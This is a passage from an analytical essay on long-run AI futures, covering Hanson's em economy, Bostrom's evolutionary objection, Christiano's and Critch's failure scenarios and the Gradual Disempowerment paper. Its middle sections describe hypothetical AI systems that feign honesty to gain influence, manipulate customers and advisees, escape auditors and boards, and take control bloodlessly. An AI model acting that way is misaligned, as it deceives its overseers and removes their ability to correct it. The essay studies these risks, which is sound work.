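When a is 1, the two outputs add together. A higher a makes the switch more sudden, and a lower one more gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and helped it. The industrial transition would therefore be very slow, reaching its midpoint only in 2020. At the midpoint, the formula gives a doubling time of about 12.5 years, or growth of nearly 6% a year. Actual world growth around 2020 was closer to 3%, which counts against the preferred version.

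Hanson's estimates of when the next mode will arrive are even vaguer. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions give dates from 2067 to 2120. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people would be dead before they could check it. Hanson thought his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than those of dates. In the abstract of the final version, he writes only that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode.

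Economic growth may also not have come in distinct modes. Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that continuous acceleration could have produced the same history, and David Roodman models it that way in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Hanson's modes fit the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the simplest accelerating curve, which also reached infinity in 2004. But his model uses eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points, so it should fit better than a simpler curve.

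Bryan Caplan, an economist and friendly critic of Hanson's, wrote on Econlib (2016) that a claim as extraordinary as monthly doubling needs extraordinary evidence, and that Hanson doesn't have it. History does not provide that evidence. *The Age of Em* has a better argument, based on how long factories today take to produce their own mass in new equipment. The economy can't currently grow that fast because workers take about twenty years to grow up. If factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, this bottleneck would disappear.

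### Why copying drives down wages

The workers in Hanson's economy are brain emulations, or "ems". To make one, engineers scan a person's brain and run a computer model with the same connections. The em has that person's memories and habits of mind. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers would need to know how each type of brain cell processes signals, but not why the brain as a whole produces thought. He expected emulation to become cheap within about a century.

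An em is also a file that anyone with spare hardware can copy. Training one em as a lawyer therefore produces as many lawyers as there are computers to run them, which removes the scarcity that keeps skilled wages high.

Suppose employers in a city will pay engineers an hourly wage of $100,000 divided by the number of engineers, so each extra engineer is worth a little less. An em engineer costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware, energy and cooling.

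| Engineers | Hourly wage | Surplus for each em | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $50 | $48 | $96,000 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $8 | $80,000 |
| 50,000 | $2 | $0 | $0 |

At $50 an hour, running another copy is very profitable, so people keep adding copies until there are 50,000 and the wage barely covers the $2 an hour it costs to run one. A human engineer who needs $15 an hour to live on drops out once there are more than about 6,700 engineers. If better hardware later halves the running cost to $1, the wage falls to $1 and the city has 100,000 engineers. Technical progress increases the number of ems rather than their income, as it did with people for most of the past.

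The last column shows why competition is necessary for wages to fall. If all engineers were copies of one woman and she controlled the copying, she would do better to stop at 2,000. But a second engineer of similar ability would gain by adding copies of his own, and then neither could keep the wage up. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 humans have become ems that compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful small changes to their minds, nearly all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of running an em.

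Ems who live at subsistence need not go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. They have little leisure, however, because they work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. "Spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that an em makes for a single task, and they end or retire when it is done. Hanson expects ems to think of a spur's end as forgetting a few hours, not as dying.

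### Firms, cities and the people who own them

Hanson expects a few huge cities, even though software can run anywhere, because signals take time to travel. He thinks ems will typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. When two such "kilo-ems" are 15 kilometres apart, a signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to go out and come back, which feels to them like a tenth of a second, about a human reaction time. At greater distances conversation becomes awkward. Ordinary humans would have to be 15,000 kilometres apart to experience the same delay.

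In Hanson's account, firms survive because someone still has to organise teams, and they grow larger and better managed. The new institution is the clan, made up of all the copies of one person. Members trust one another more than relatives do today, so clans borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over wages together. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Individual emulations would earn similar wages, but there would be more inequality among clans, firms and cities than among their counterparts today.

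Humans can't earn wages in this economy, so they have to live on what they own. Their share of the world's wealth falls while total wealth rises fast. If the economy doubles every month for a year, output grows 4,096-fold. If wealth grows at the same rate and humans' share of it falls from 100% to 1%, they end the year about 41 times as rich. Humans who owned nothing at the start still own nothing unless somebody gives them a share. Hanson therefore advises people to diversify into assets other than their own labour.

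Hanson compares humans in the em era to retired people today, whom the young rarely rob or kill. In Bet On It, Caplan complained that *The Age of Em* has very little about the lives of biological humans. Hanson's explanation is that their fate is harder to predict because they are marginal to the economy. The comparison with retirement is less comforting given how fast ems run. A kilo-em experiences a thousand years in each calendar year, so for a human to keep her shares for ten years, the legal order that protects them must last for 10,000 years of its rulers' experience. No human legal system has lasted nearly so long. Hanson thinks that instability in em civilisation would limit how long humans and slow-running ems survive.

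Whether change seems gradual or sudden also depends on how fast the observer runs. If the economy doubles every month, a kilo-em experiences about 83 years between doublings, so growth seems slower to it than growth in most countries today seems to us. To humans, the same growth would seem sudden. Hanson suggests that the era might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it.

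### What competition leaves open

Wages are the clearest case of a difference that competition erases. In the example above, a city with a $10 minimum wage would have 10,000 fairly comfortable engineers instead of 50,000 poor ones. But as Hanson explained to Gizmodo, the city would lose business to cities without such a law, and employers would have a strong reason to run hidden copies. Enforcement might have to be draconian. A worldwide limit on copying would work, but it would require close surveillance of every computer large enough to run an em. An authority that could manage this would be some way towards a singleton.

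Competition does much less to determine who owns an em. Hanson told Gizmodo that supply and demand set the price of labour but not whether the workers are slaves or citizens. He also said that slavery earns an owner little when wages are near subsistence, because nearly all of an em's earnings must be spent on keeping it running. Abolition would therefore cost employers little. Whether ems are enslaved could depend on laws and customs that people set early on, and these could give ems varying degrees of freedom. An em might have the right to veto copies of itself, refuse a job or end its life. Ems would also need protection from theft, since a thief with a copy of somebody's mind could torture it or force it to work.

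Retirement could vary similarly. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so the money that runs a kilo-em for one hour would run it for about a thousand hours at human speed. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* notes that an em with some investments could live on the returns at a very slow speed instead of being deleted. A law that guaranteed this to every long-lived em would raise the cost of labour only slightly. If the law also covered every spur, the number of pensioners would grow much faster and the law would be harder to sustain.

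Early accidents could also affect who the ems are. Hanson expects the first people to be scanned, and the first cities to run ems, to gain an advantage. How many share it depends on which of the three necessary technologies arrives last. If cheap computers come last, everyone can see the change coming and many can prepare. If good models of brain cells come last, one group may find them without warning and move first. But the early leaders might not keep their advantage. Hanson thinks the first scans will be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones of younger people who are better able to learn.

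So the changes of trajectory that interested Beckstead could happen in the em economy, through the legal status of ems, the security of human property and the choice of people to copy. Each change can last only if it puts those who adopt it at little competitive disadvantage, and even a small disadvantage can matter if competition goes on for long enough.

### Bostrom's evolutionary objection

Bostrom made a general version of this point in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), twelve years before Hanson's book. He asked what would happen if minds that can be copied and edited competed without central control. In one scenario, uploaded people hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules that do each task more efficiently. Eventually nothing resembling a whole person remains, and perhaps nothing conscious. In another scenario, the minds remain, but competition removes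 play, humour, love and art because they no longer help anyone survive or multiply. He concluded that only a singleton might prevent such an outcome.

Bostrom returned to the danger in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes, where he imagined "a Disneyland without children", a society of astonishing wealth and technology with nobody there to benefit from it.

In the wage example, the wage is $2 and an em costs $2 to run. A modified em that does the same work but costs $1.80 to run makes a profit, so competition from its copies pushes the wage down to $1.80, and every unmodified em then runs at a loss. This happens even if the modification removed some capacity for daydreaming, because wages don't reflect that loss. No single step needs to be violent, or even unwelcome to the person who takes it.

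If Bostrom is right, the em economy could suffer the slow erosion of value that MacAskill and Assadi count as an existential catastrophe. Improvements in the treatment of ems would also be temporary, because competition would lead to the same valueless outcome however well ems were treated at first. The em economy would then have two kinds of long-run outcome, depending on whether anyone controlled selection in time, which would support Dichotomy.

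Scott Alexander made a related objection in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He imagined a spectrum from the present world to an economy that has removed humans as labourers, investors and finally consumers. Ems with leisure time are somewhere along it, and ems without leisure are further on. He expected competition to push the economy towards the far end, with firms drugging and altering ems until they thought only about their work. He was not sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious.

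Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Alexander on Age of Em*, argues that this view underrates how useful human traits are. He says that workers who take breaks get more done, that people whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities they would miss if they stayed focused, and that love and friendship help people form working relationships. Evolution produced these traits because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks employers would adapt most of them rather than discard them. He adds that Alexander, who worked full-time as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his spare time, was just the kind of person an em economy would copy. *The Age of Em* also argues that the brain is so complex that engineers could make only a limited set of small changes without breaking it.

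This is a reasonable answer about the first ems, but Bostrom's objection is about the long term, and Hanson wrote in the same reply that he was not offering "any long term assurances". If ems run a thousand times faster than people, the period in which nobody can redesign a brain may also be short in calendar time. In an earlier, harsher account of the selection, which Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010) quotes, Hanson expected investors to make trillions of copies of a few dozen people and to try trillions of small changes to each. The successful ems would have little interest in children and would accept death, long hours and near-subsistence wages. Caplan thought investors would start with the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and concluded on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had overstated the difference between ems and other kinds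 of AI.

In *The Evolution-Is-Over Fallacy*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes selection as a robust feature of decentralised competition that would end only under complete collective control. Anything less would create a new environment to which creatures adapt. He and Bostrom largely agree on this, but differ over whether the result would be a catastrophe. In his book, Hanson argues that we would seem as strange to our ancestors as ems do to us, and asks readers to try to see the em world from its residents' point of view before disowning them. A commenter in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* concluded that the dispute is about fundamental values.

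Part of the disagreement between Hanson and Bostrom is about facts. Hanson's appeal to our ancestors works for changes of taste and custom, where somebody is still there to enjoy the new way of life, but not if selection removes consciousness. Nobody knows whether an unconscious system could do every job as cheaply as a conscious one, and the answer determines whether Bostrom's first scenario is a real danger. His second scenario requires only that joy is a cost to employers. Hanson's evidence on breaks and friendship makes that less likely for minds still close to ours.

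Caplan raised a more basic worry on Bet On It, that Hanson assumes ems are as human as we are. If ems have no experiences, the em economy is Bostrom's empty society from the start, however well it treats them. Almost all of its value would then come from the share of wealth that biological humans keep.

### If AI comes without emulation

The detailed predictions in *The Age of Em* depend on emulation arriving before other kinds of human-level AI. Hanson judged from past progress that other AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when the first ems appeared, leaving a substantial period of high demand for em labour. Alexander accepted most of the book's claims about what would follow from cheap ems but disagreed about how likely they are to be the next great change. Since then, companies have put large language models to work on many office tasks, while nobody has emulated a human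 brain, so Hanson's assumption about the order looks doubtful.

In a research proposal that Open Philanthropy published, Hanson planned to spend three years on the alternative, a multipolar scenario in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools, with costs and values distributed much as they are in software today. He has also kept his growth forecast when writing about AI risk in general. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply to him, he expects the world economy to enter a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months or faster.

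The argument about wages applies to such software almost unchanged, because it requires only that workers be cheap to copy and that owners compete. Hanson's best answer to Bostrom applies less well. He told Horgan that ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, whereas programmers can choose the desires of a program they write directly. Systems trained on human writing may pick up some human habits, but their developers don't have to preserve a tangled brain to keep the system working, so competition could remove those habits sooner than it would in ems.

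Ownership might differ too. In Hanson's scenario, ems copied from at least a thousand people compete for work, and free ems can own property and demand rights. If a few companies supply all the AI workers, each company is more like the engineer who controls all her own copies. It can limit supply and keep the surplus, at least until a competitor offers something as good.

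## Competing automated firms: Christiano's and Critch's scenarios

In Hanson's economy, ems do nearly all the work, but humans and free ems still own firms and decide what to do with the profits. Christiano and Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, have each described how owners might lose that power once software manages firms as well as staffing them. Neither scenario requires a single dominant system. Christiano assumed that AI would spread widely through the economy, but thought the same problems would arise inside one laboratory if takeoff were very fast.

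### Goals that are easy to measure

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts by contrasting two tasks: persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice, and helping him decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A campaign can persuade Bob by trying many methods and keeping the ones that work. Helping him decide is harder because it requires understanding the situation, which trial and error can't replace. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise a person's wealth on paper than her real control over resources.

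Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help most with goals that people can measure over short periods. He expects people to give AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they want. Profit, for example, is a proxy for how much good a company does its customers. It works fairly well while companies earn the most by making better products. With capable enough AI, manipulating customers and capturing regulators may be more profitable. Police forces could similarly reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers would persuade them that their money was having an effect when it was not.

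For a while, people notice such failures and improve the proxies. Eventually the economy becomes too complicated for people to understand without help, and they have to leave the repairs to AI systems, which also pursue something measurable, though perhaps over a longer period. Millions of systems then resist large reforms, which threaten their goals. A country that stops using the systems falls behind economically and militarily.

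Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and informed observers could reasonably argue that the systems' aims were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. By the time civilisation spread to other stars, current human values would be "just one of many forces in the world", and a fairly weak one.

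In Part I, the loss grows with the degree of proxy failure. If companies put a tenth of their effort into manipulation, their customers lose much less than if they put in nine tenths. Since human values keep some influence, the future could have any value between nothing and the best possible, which goes against Dichotomy. The ability to correct mistakes, however, could disappear at a particular point, when proxies start to fail faster than people can repair them. People might not notice that point, just as they don't notice the takeover in Greaves's Secret lock-in.

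### Systems that seek influence

Part II concerns AI systems that want influence for its own sake. Training keeps systems that score well, and a system that wants influence has a reason to score well because good performance earns it more responsibility. If people give more power to systems that seem honest, its best strategy is to seem honest. Tests therefore can't easily distinguish it from a system that just wants to do its job.

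Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that they would appear by default. They could be common because influence is useful for a great many goals, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to.

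Influence-seeking systems behave well as long as people could recover from a revolt. A few fail early, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people deal with these small failures competently, they may never get the medium-sized disaster that would persuade them to pay for a proper solution. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts some automated systems, whose failures disrupt others. At that point, influence-seeking systems gain more by taking control than by continuing to cooperate, and afterwards people can't get rid of them. The takeover could also be bloodless. Military leaders might issue an order, find that no person or machine carries it out, and discover that their response to the problem fails in the same way.

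Here people lose control at a point of no return. They may be living very well shortly before it, because the systems gain influence by being useful. A small increase in society's dependence on automation usually makes little difference, but it is decisive if it removes the last chance of recovery. Work on this problem mainly changes the probability of a catastrophe, which is the effect to look for under Maxipok.

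Christiano expects a rapid transition from the world of Part I to the world of Part II, and he sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that has stopped pursuing the proxy.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI, or make it pursue what people intend, makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that people succeed, and he thought the loss would be close to 100% if they failed as badly as possible. An expected loss of 15% could come from a 15% chance of losing everything or a 30% chance of losing half, so his estimate does not show how much of the danger is gradual.

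### The production web

Critch's scenario appears in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins when several technology companies sell a "management assistant", software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, internal messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including settling quarrels among staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

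Next, the most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Some supply materials, construction and power, while others use robots to make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can operate without input from the rest of the economy. One member develops an engineering version of the software that can also improve the management version. Within a few years, most of these firms replace nearly all their human workers with software and robots, and give the departing workers generous retirement packages.

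The firms then outgrow oversight. Banks run by people are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful record of what they do. They also sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to bring an antitrust case against them, because American antitrust law judges companies largely by whether they harm consumers. Even their own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

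In the last stage, everyone realises that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer need to keep people content, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans die out.

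Human control declines gradually in this scenario, but there are two thresholds: people become unable to shut the firms down, and the shrinking supply of food and water falls below what they need to live. If the process stopped partway, humanity would survive with less power and fewer resources, and the loss would depend on how far the process had gone.

### An outcome that does not depend on who acts

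Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers, and the outcome is extinction. In another, which also ends in extinction, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries must follow or lose significance.

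He calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process and gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

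In the production web, competition keeps automation going. If one firm refuses to automate, a faster firm takes its customers, and if one country regulates strictly, production moves to another. Making one company's AI safe, or shutting that company down, may therefore not stop the process, because another firm can take the next step. Critch wants developers to build AI systems that care strongly about human survival, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and create ways for firms and states to cooperate. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what level is tolerable. Processes that competition sustains in this way can also be good, and he supports a proposal for competing private regulators of AI because it might start one.

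The fast and slow versions of Critch's story end the same way, so the speed of events matters less than one might expect. In the fastest version, a company releases software for automated bargaining, and within 150 days organisations run by that software have struck deals with almost every major company. In the second year they cover the Earth with factories that each take about six hours to build and produce five more factories a day. In a separate pair of stories, two countries threaten to annihilate each other if their AI monitoring systems detect an attack, and a false alarm kills everyone, whether a machine or a misinformed team of people launches the weapons.

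If the process is this robust, the long-run outcome depends only on whether somebody stops it in time. Most early differences have no lasting effect, just as they don't under Yudkowsky's singleton. For example, it doesn't matter in the long run which firm leads or whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

However, the market might not be that robust. One reader objected that Critch assumes much of the economy always adopts the most efficient arrangement, whereas big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. Neither Critch nor Christiano gave data or a formal model showing how strong the competitive pressure would be, though researchers have since begun to observe AI agents trading in small test markets. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

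### Would well-aligned AI get its owners out of the race?

Christiano accepted much of Critch's concern about competition but thought the production web made sense only if the AI systems were badly aligned. He asked Critch to describe a decision in which an AI chief executive that truly served its shareholders would help to kill them. He argued that such an executive would automate its firm, trade with other automated firms, produce as efficiently as it could and use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If the market as a whole were heading for disaster, it would explain this to the board and try to arrange a way to avoid it, since the disaster would defeat its own purposes.

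He also thought restraint would cost little. Suppose most of the economy saves 99% of its returns, while people who want to spend something on human welfare save 95%. Christiano estimated that these people's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of returns saved, their share falls by only about 31%. But the loss is this small only because they save nearly everything. If they saved 25%, their share would fall to about a thousandth of what it was, even though they would be ten times as rich.

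Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that only a few governments would need to agree. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together had about two fifths of the world economy. He expected these governments to stop unregulated competition, much as they have avoided nuclear war, if their AI advisers honestly told them it would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. He made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone can block them. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask well-aligned AI systems to design the methods of cooperation.

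Critch replied that boards, watching their competitors, would take the decisive step. At first, the AI chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal, and antitrust law may make it harder to try.

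He thought states could fail in the same way. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values, and a group within one of them cares only about efficiency. The group makes its country more productive, so it gains influence there, and the rival country encourages a similar group of its own to keep up. Each advantage is too small to alarm regulators, but they add up over time. Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that such a race between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

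Christiano did not see why people who care only about power would outcompete people who care about human welfare but invest just as carefully. Critch answered that the easiest way to invest in influence is often to fund or copy the power-seekers, and that simple goals such as production make it easier for groups to cooperate. Christiano asked for an example, pointing out that if American and Chinese manufacturers cooperated by sharing their technical secrets, those that shared would lose to those that sold theirs. They did not settle this point, which leaves a gap in Critch's account of how the power-seekers would win.

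Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating almost full alignment as full alignment. If each step preserves 99.99% of what people want, 10,000 steps preserve about 37%, and a million preserve almost nothing. Christiano considered an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants to be a central example of misalignment, and he saw preventing this as the purpose of alignment research.

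The other part concerned how much work supervision takes. A participant in the discussion suggested that Critch was imagining checks that a small team could finish in a few days, but that competition would still prevent. If checks instead take much of the effort that went into training the system, the system was never well aligned, and Christiano's diagnosis looks better.

### The cost of an agreement

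The argument resumed in 2025, after the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* extended this kind of worry to culture and the state. A critic argued that people with aligned AI systems could keep roughly their present shares of wealth and influence without any agreement, because AI would represent each of them cheaply and well. The critic expected competition to do serious damage, such as boiling the oceans through industrial growth, but thought protecting people from it would not be very expensive.

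One of the paper's authors conceded that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, but worried that races would still be hard to avoid because competition operates on so many levels. For this author, the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. Humanity may be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, people may walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

An invented example with two firms shows how the cost matters. Each firm has an AI chief executive that faithfully serves the firm's owners, and each can keep or drop the board meetings that check the AI's decisions. In each cell, the first number is the value to firm A's owners and the second is the value to firm B's.

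| | B keeps the checks | B drops the checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the checks** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A drops the checks** | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A's owners gain 2 if their firm drops the checks, and B's owners are in the same position. Without an agreement, both firms drop them and end up with 4 each instead of 10. Better alignment alone does not change this, since an AI that serves A's owners and can't influence B will recommend dropping the checks.

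Now suppose the firms can sign an enforceable agreement to keep the checks, which costs each of them c in negotiation and inspections. Each firm then gets 10 − c, so both are better off signing if

**10 − c > 4, or c < 6**

If the agreement costs more than 6 per firm, both keep racing, although they know they would be better off if neither did. The penalty for breaking the agreement must also be more than 2, the amount a firm could gain by breaking it.

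AI could lower the cost of an agreement between the firms, for instance by inspecting each firm's systems for the other without revealing any secrets. The effect would be abrupt. A fall in the cost from 12 to 8 changes nothing, while a fall from 7 to 5 leads both firms to leave the race. The expected effect can still be smooth, though, if nobody knows the cost in advance.

Honest forecasts could also help. If AI advisers show that the race will end with the owners' deaths, which they value at −90 rather than 4, an agreement is worth signing at any cost below 100. These numbers illustrate Shulman's argument. Critch worries that the danger arrives in small pieces. Suppose that the race has 100 steps, that each firm's owners lose 0.1 at each step, and that an agreement to prevent any one step costs each firm 1. No single step is worth preventing, but together the steps leave each firm's owners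 worse off by 10. A single agreement to prevent them all would be well worth signing if it also cost each firm 1, but somebody would have to foresee the whole series and persuade both boards to act before the harm was obvious.

The table also leaves out everyone except the owners. Critch quotes an example from Katja Grace in which Bob gets a thriving business while the AI that runs it gets the future. Bob may know this and accept the bargain because the loss falls mainly on other people. If both firms belong to people like Bob, the owners have little reason to pay for even a cheap agreement.

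Governments could fail the public in a similar way. The *Gradual Disempowerment* author imagined a state whose factions fight over the instructions for its AI, some wanting world peace and others national advantage. The AI ends up serving the growth of one power structure, and everyone outside it is permanently marginalised. The critic agreed that aligning AI with a goal so far from the interests of humanity as a whole could be an existential problem.

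## Gradual disempowerment through economy, culture and state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that restarted this debate, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI because it is cheaper or better. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or a plot among AI systems. A conference version, *Position* (2025), appeared as a position paper, a fair label because it offers reasoning and historical examples but does not test the argument on data.

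They use "alignment" for societies as well as machines. A system is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. The argument makes six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, are fairly well aligned with human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
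3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, humanity will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep itself alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

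### Why the economy serves people

Boycotts, strikes and votes are explicit controls, which people use on purpose. Implicit alignment, in which the economy meets people's needs without anyone planning it, is harder to see. Someone who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas, few of whom care about her in particular. They work for money, and she can pay them mainly because somebody pays for her work too.

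According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP in the United States, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has been remarkably stable for over a century. People therefore account for most of both demand and supply. If AI replaced all human workers, labour's share would fall to zero. Consumer spending would lose its main source of funds, and how far it fell would depend on who owned the machines. It might not collapse, because people could still spend dividends, pensions and state benefits.

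Kulveit states the core of the argument in a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to the economy and the state and because culture depends on them to carry it. Once human thought stops being useful, we should expect these systems to serve people less well.

Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. Someone still has to decide what to calculate with a calculator, for example. If AI can also make such decisions, people may have no harder tasks to move on to.

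Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives to make the replacement:

- **Competitive pressure.** As in Critch's production web, firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to faster rivals.
- **Scalability.** AI workers are as easy to copy as Hanson's ems, while each human expert needs years of training.
- **Gaps in governance.** Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to people but have few equivalents for AI. If a worker earns $20 an hour and costs her employer $26 after these charges, an AI that does the job for $23 will replace her, although it costs more than her wage.
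- **Anticipatory disinvestment.** People stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. If students avoid radiology for this reason, hospitals run short of radiologists and have to buy the machines.

Wages may give little warning that workers are losing their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified simulation, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI automates every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete, so workers would be doing well for most of the time their bargaining power was declining.

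### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs, customs, art and media, which compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a good recipe does, while others exploit human weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed people to carry them. This has limited how harmful they can be, since a sect that forbids its members to grow food, for example, will not last long.

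AI systems that create, recommend and respond to culture could remove this limit. An ideology that ruined all its human followers might survive because machines kept repeating it. AI could also produce and test new ideas much faster, so people would have less time to grow wary of them, as they slowly did with spam e-mail. People also have good reasons to let AI into their cultural lives, since it offers patience and affection that many cannot easily get from others.

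Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early example of a cultural pattern passing from one AI system to another. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, and their writing became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small. Sydney became famous because it fascinated human readers, so the case does not yet show that such a pattern can spread between AI systems without people.

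### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Rulers have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff government offices. A government that depends on skilled taxpayers has a reason to educate them. One that depends on soldiers must avoid enraging their families, and the soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence was a key reason states became more inclusive.

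AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. Governments could live on taxes from AI companies, and their police and armies could use machines that never refuse an order. Governments might also predict protests and stop them early. AI systems could draft laws so complicated that citizens would need other AI systems to explain them. Governments would have strong reasons to adopt AI in these ways, because rival states might do so first, and because software costs less than officials and does not take bribes or form factions.

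Elections might continue even as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that once software allocates public money at machine speed, human deliberation seems too slow, which gives institutions a reason to remove it. This causal account is plausible but presented without data.

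### How one failure spreads to the others

A healthy system may correct a failing one, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same links. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape public policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could similarly lobby against limits on automation and pay for campaigns that praise it.

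Even a successful fix in the economy, culture or the state can create a problem in one of the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy what they need again, but they now rely on the government for their income, and the government no longer needs their taxes. Society could respond by giving voters more direct power, but that would increase the incentive to manipulate them. If the government then regulates what people read and watch to protect them from manipulation, officials gain control over what voters know.

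This reasoning shows that the links between the systems can spread harm. Whether they will spread more harm than help depends on which system weakens first and how quickly the others respond. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate either of these.

### Losing a share and losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even though the economy looks prosperous.

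The paper compares relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped many of them produce more elaborate traditional art and build stronger connections between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

Rising prices could cause absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's incomes double, but AI companies that want land and energy bid up the price of both fourfold. A household can then afford only half as much land and energy as before, even if entertainment has become almost free. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because other customers pay better.

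Relative disempowerment is a matter of degree, since the human share of influence could end up at 80% or 8%. How bad a small share would be depends partly on what the rest of the economy does. If the AI-controlled part produces nothing of value, and the future's value is proportional to the resources people direct, a permanent fall in their share from 100% to 40% destroys 60% of that value. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on where one sets Greaves's threshold. The loss is smaller if AI systems use their share for something worthwhile, such as happy lives of their own. It is also smaller if a comfortable life for everyone on Earth is most of what matters, because people could afford that with a tiny share of a huge economy.

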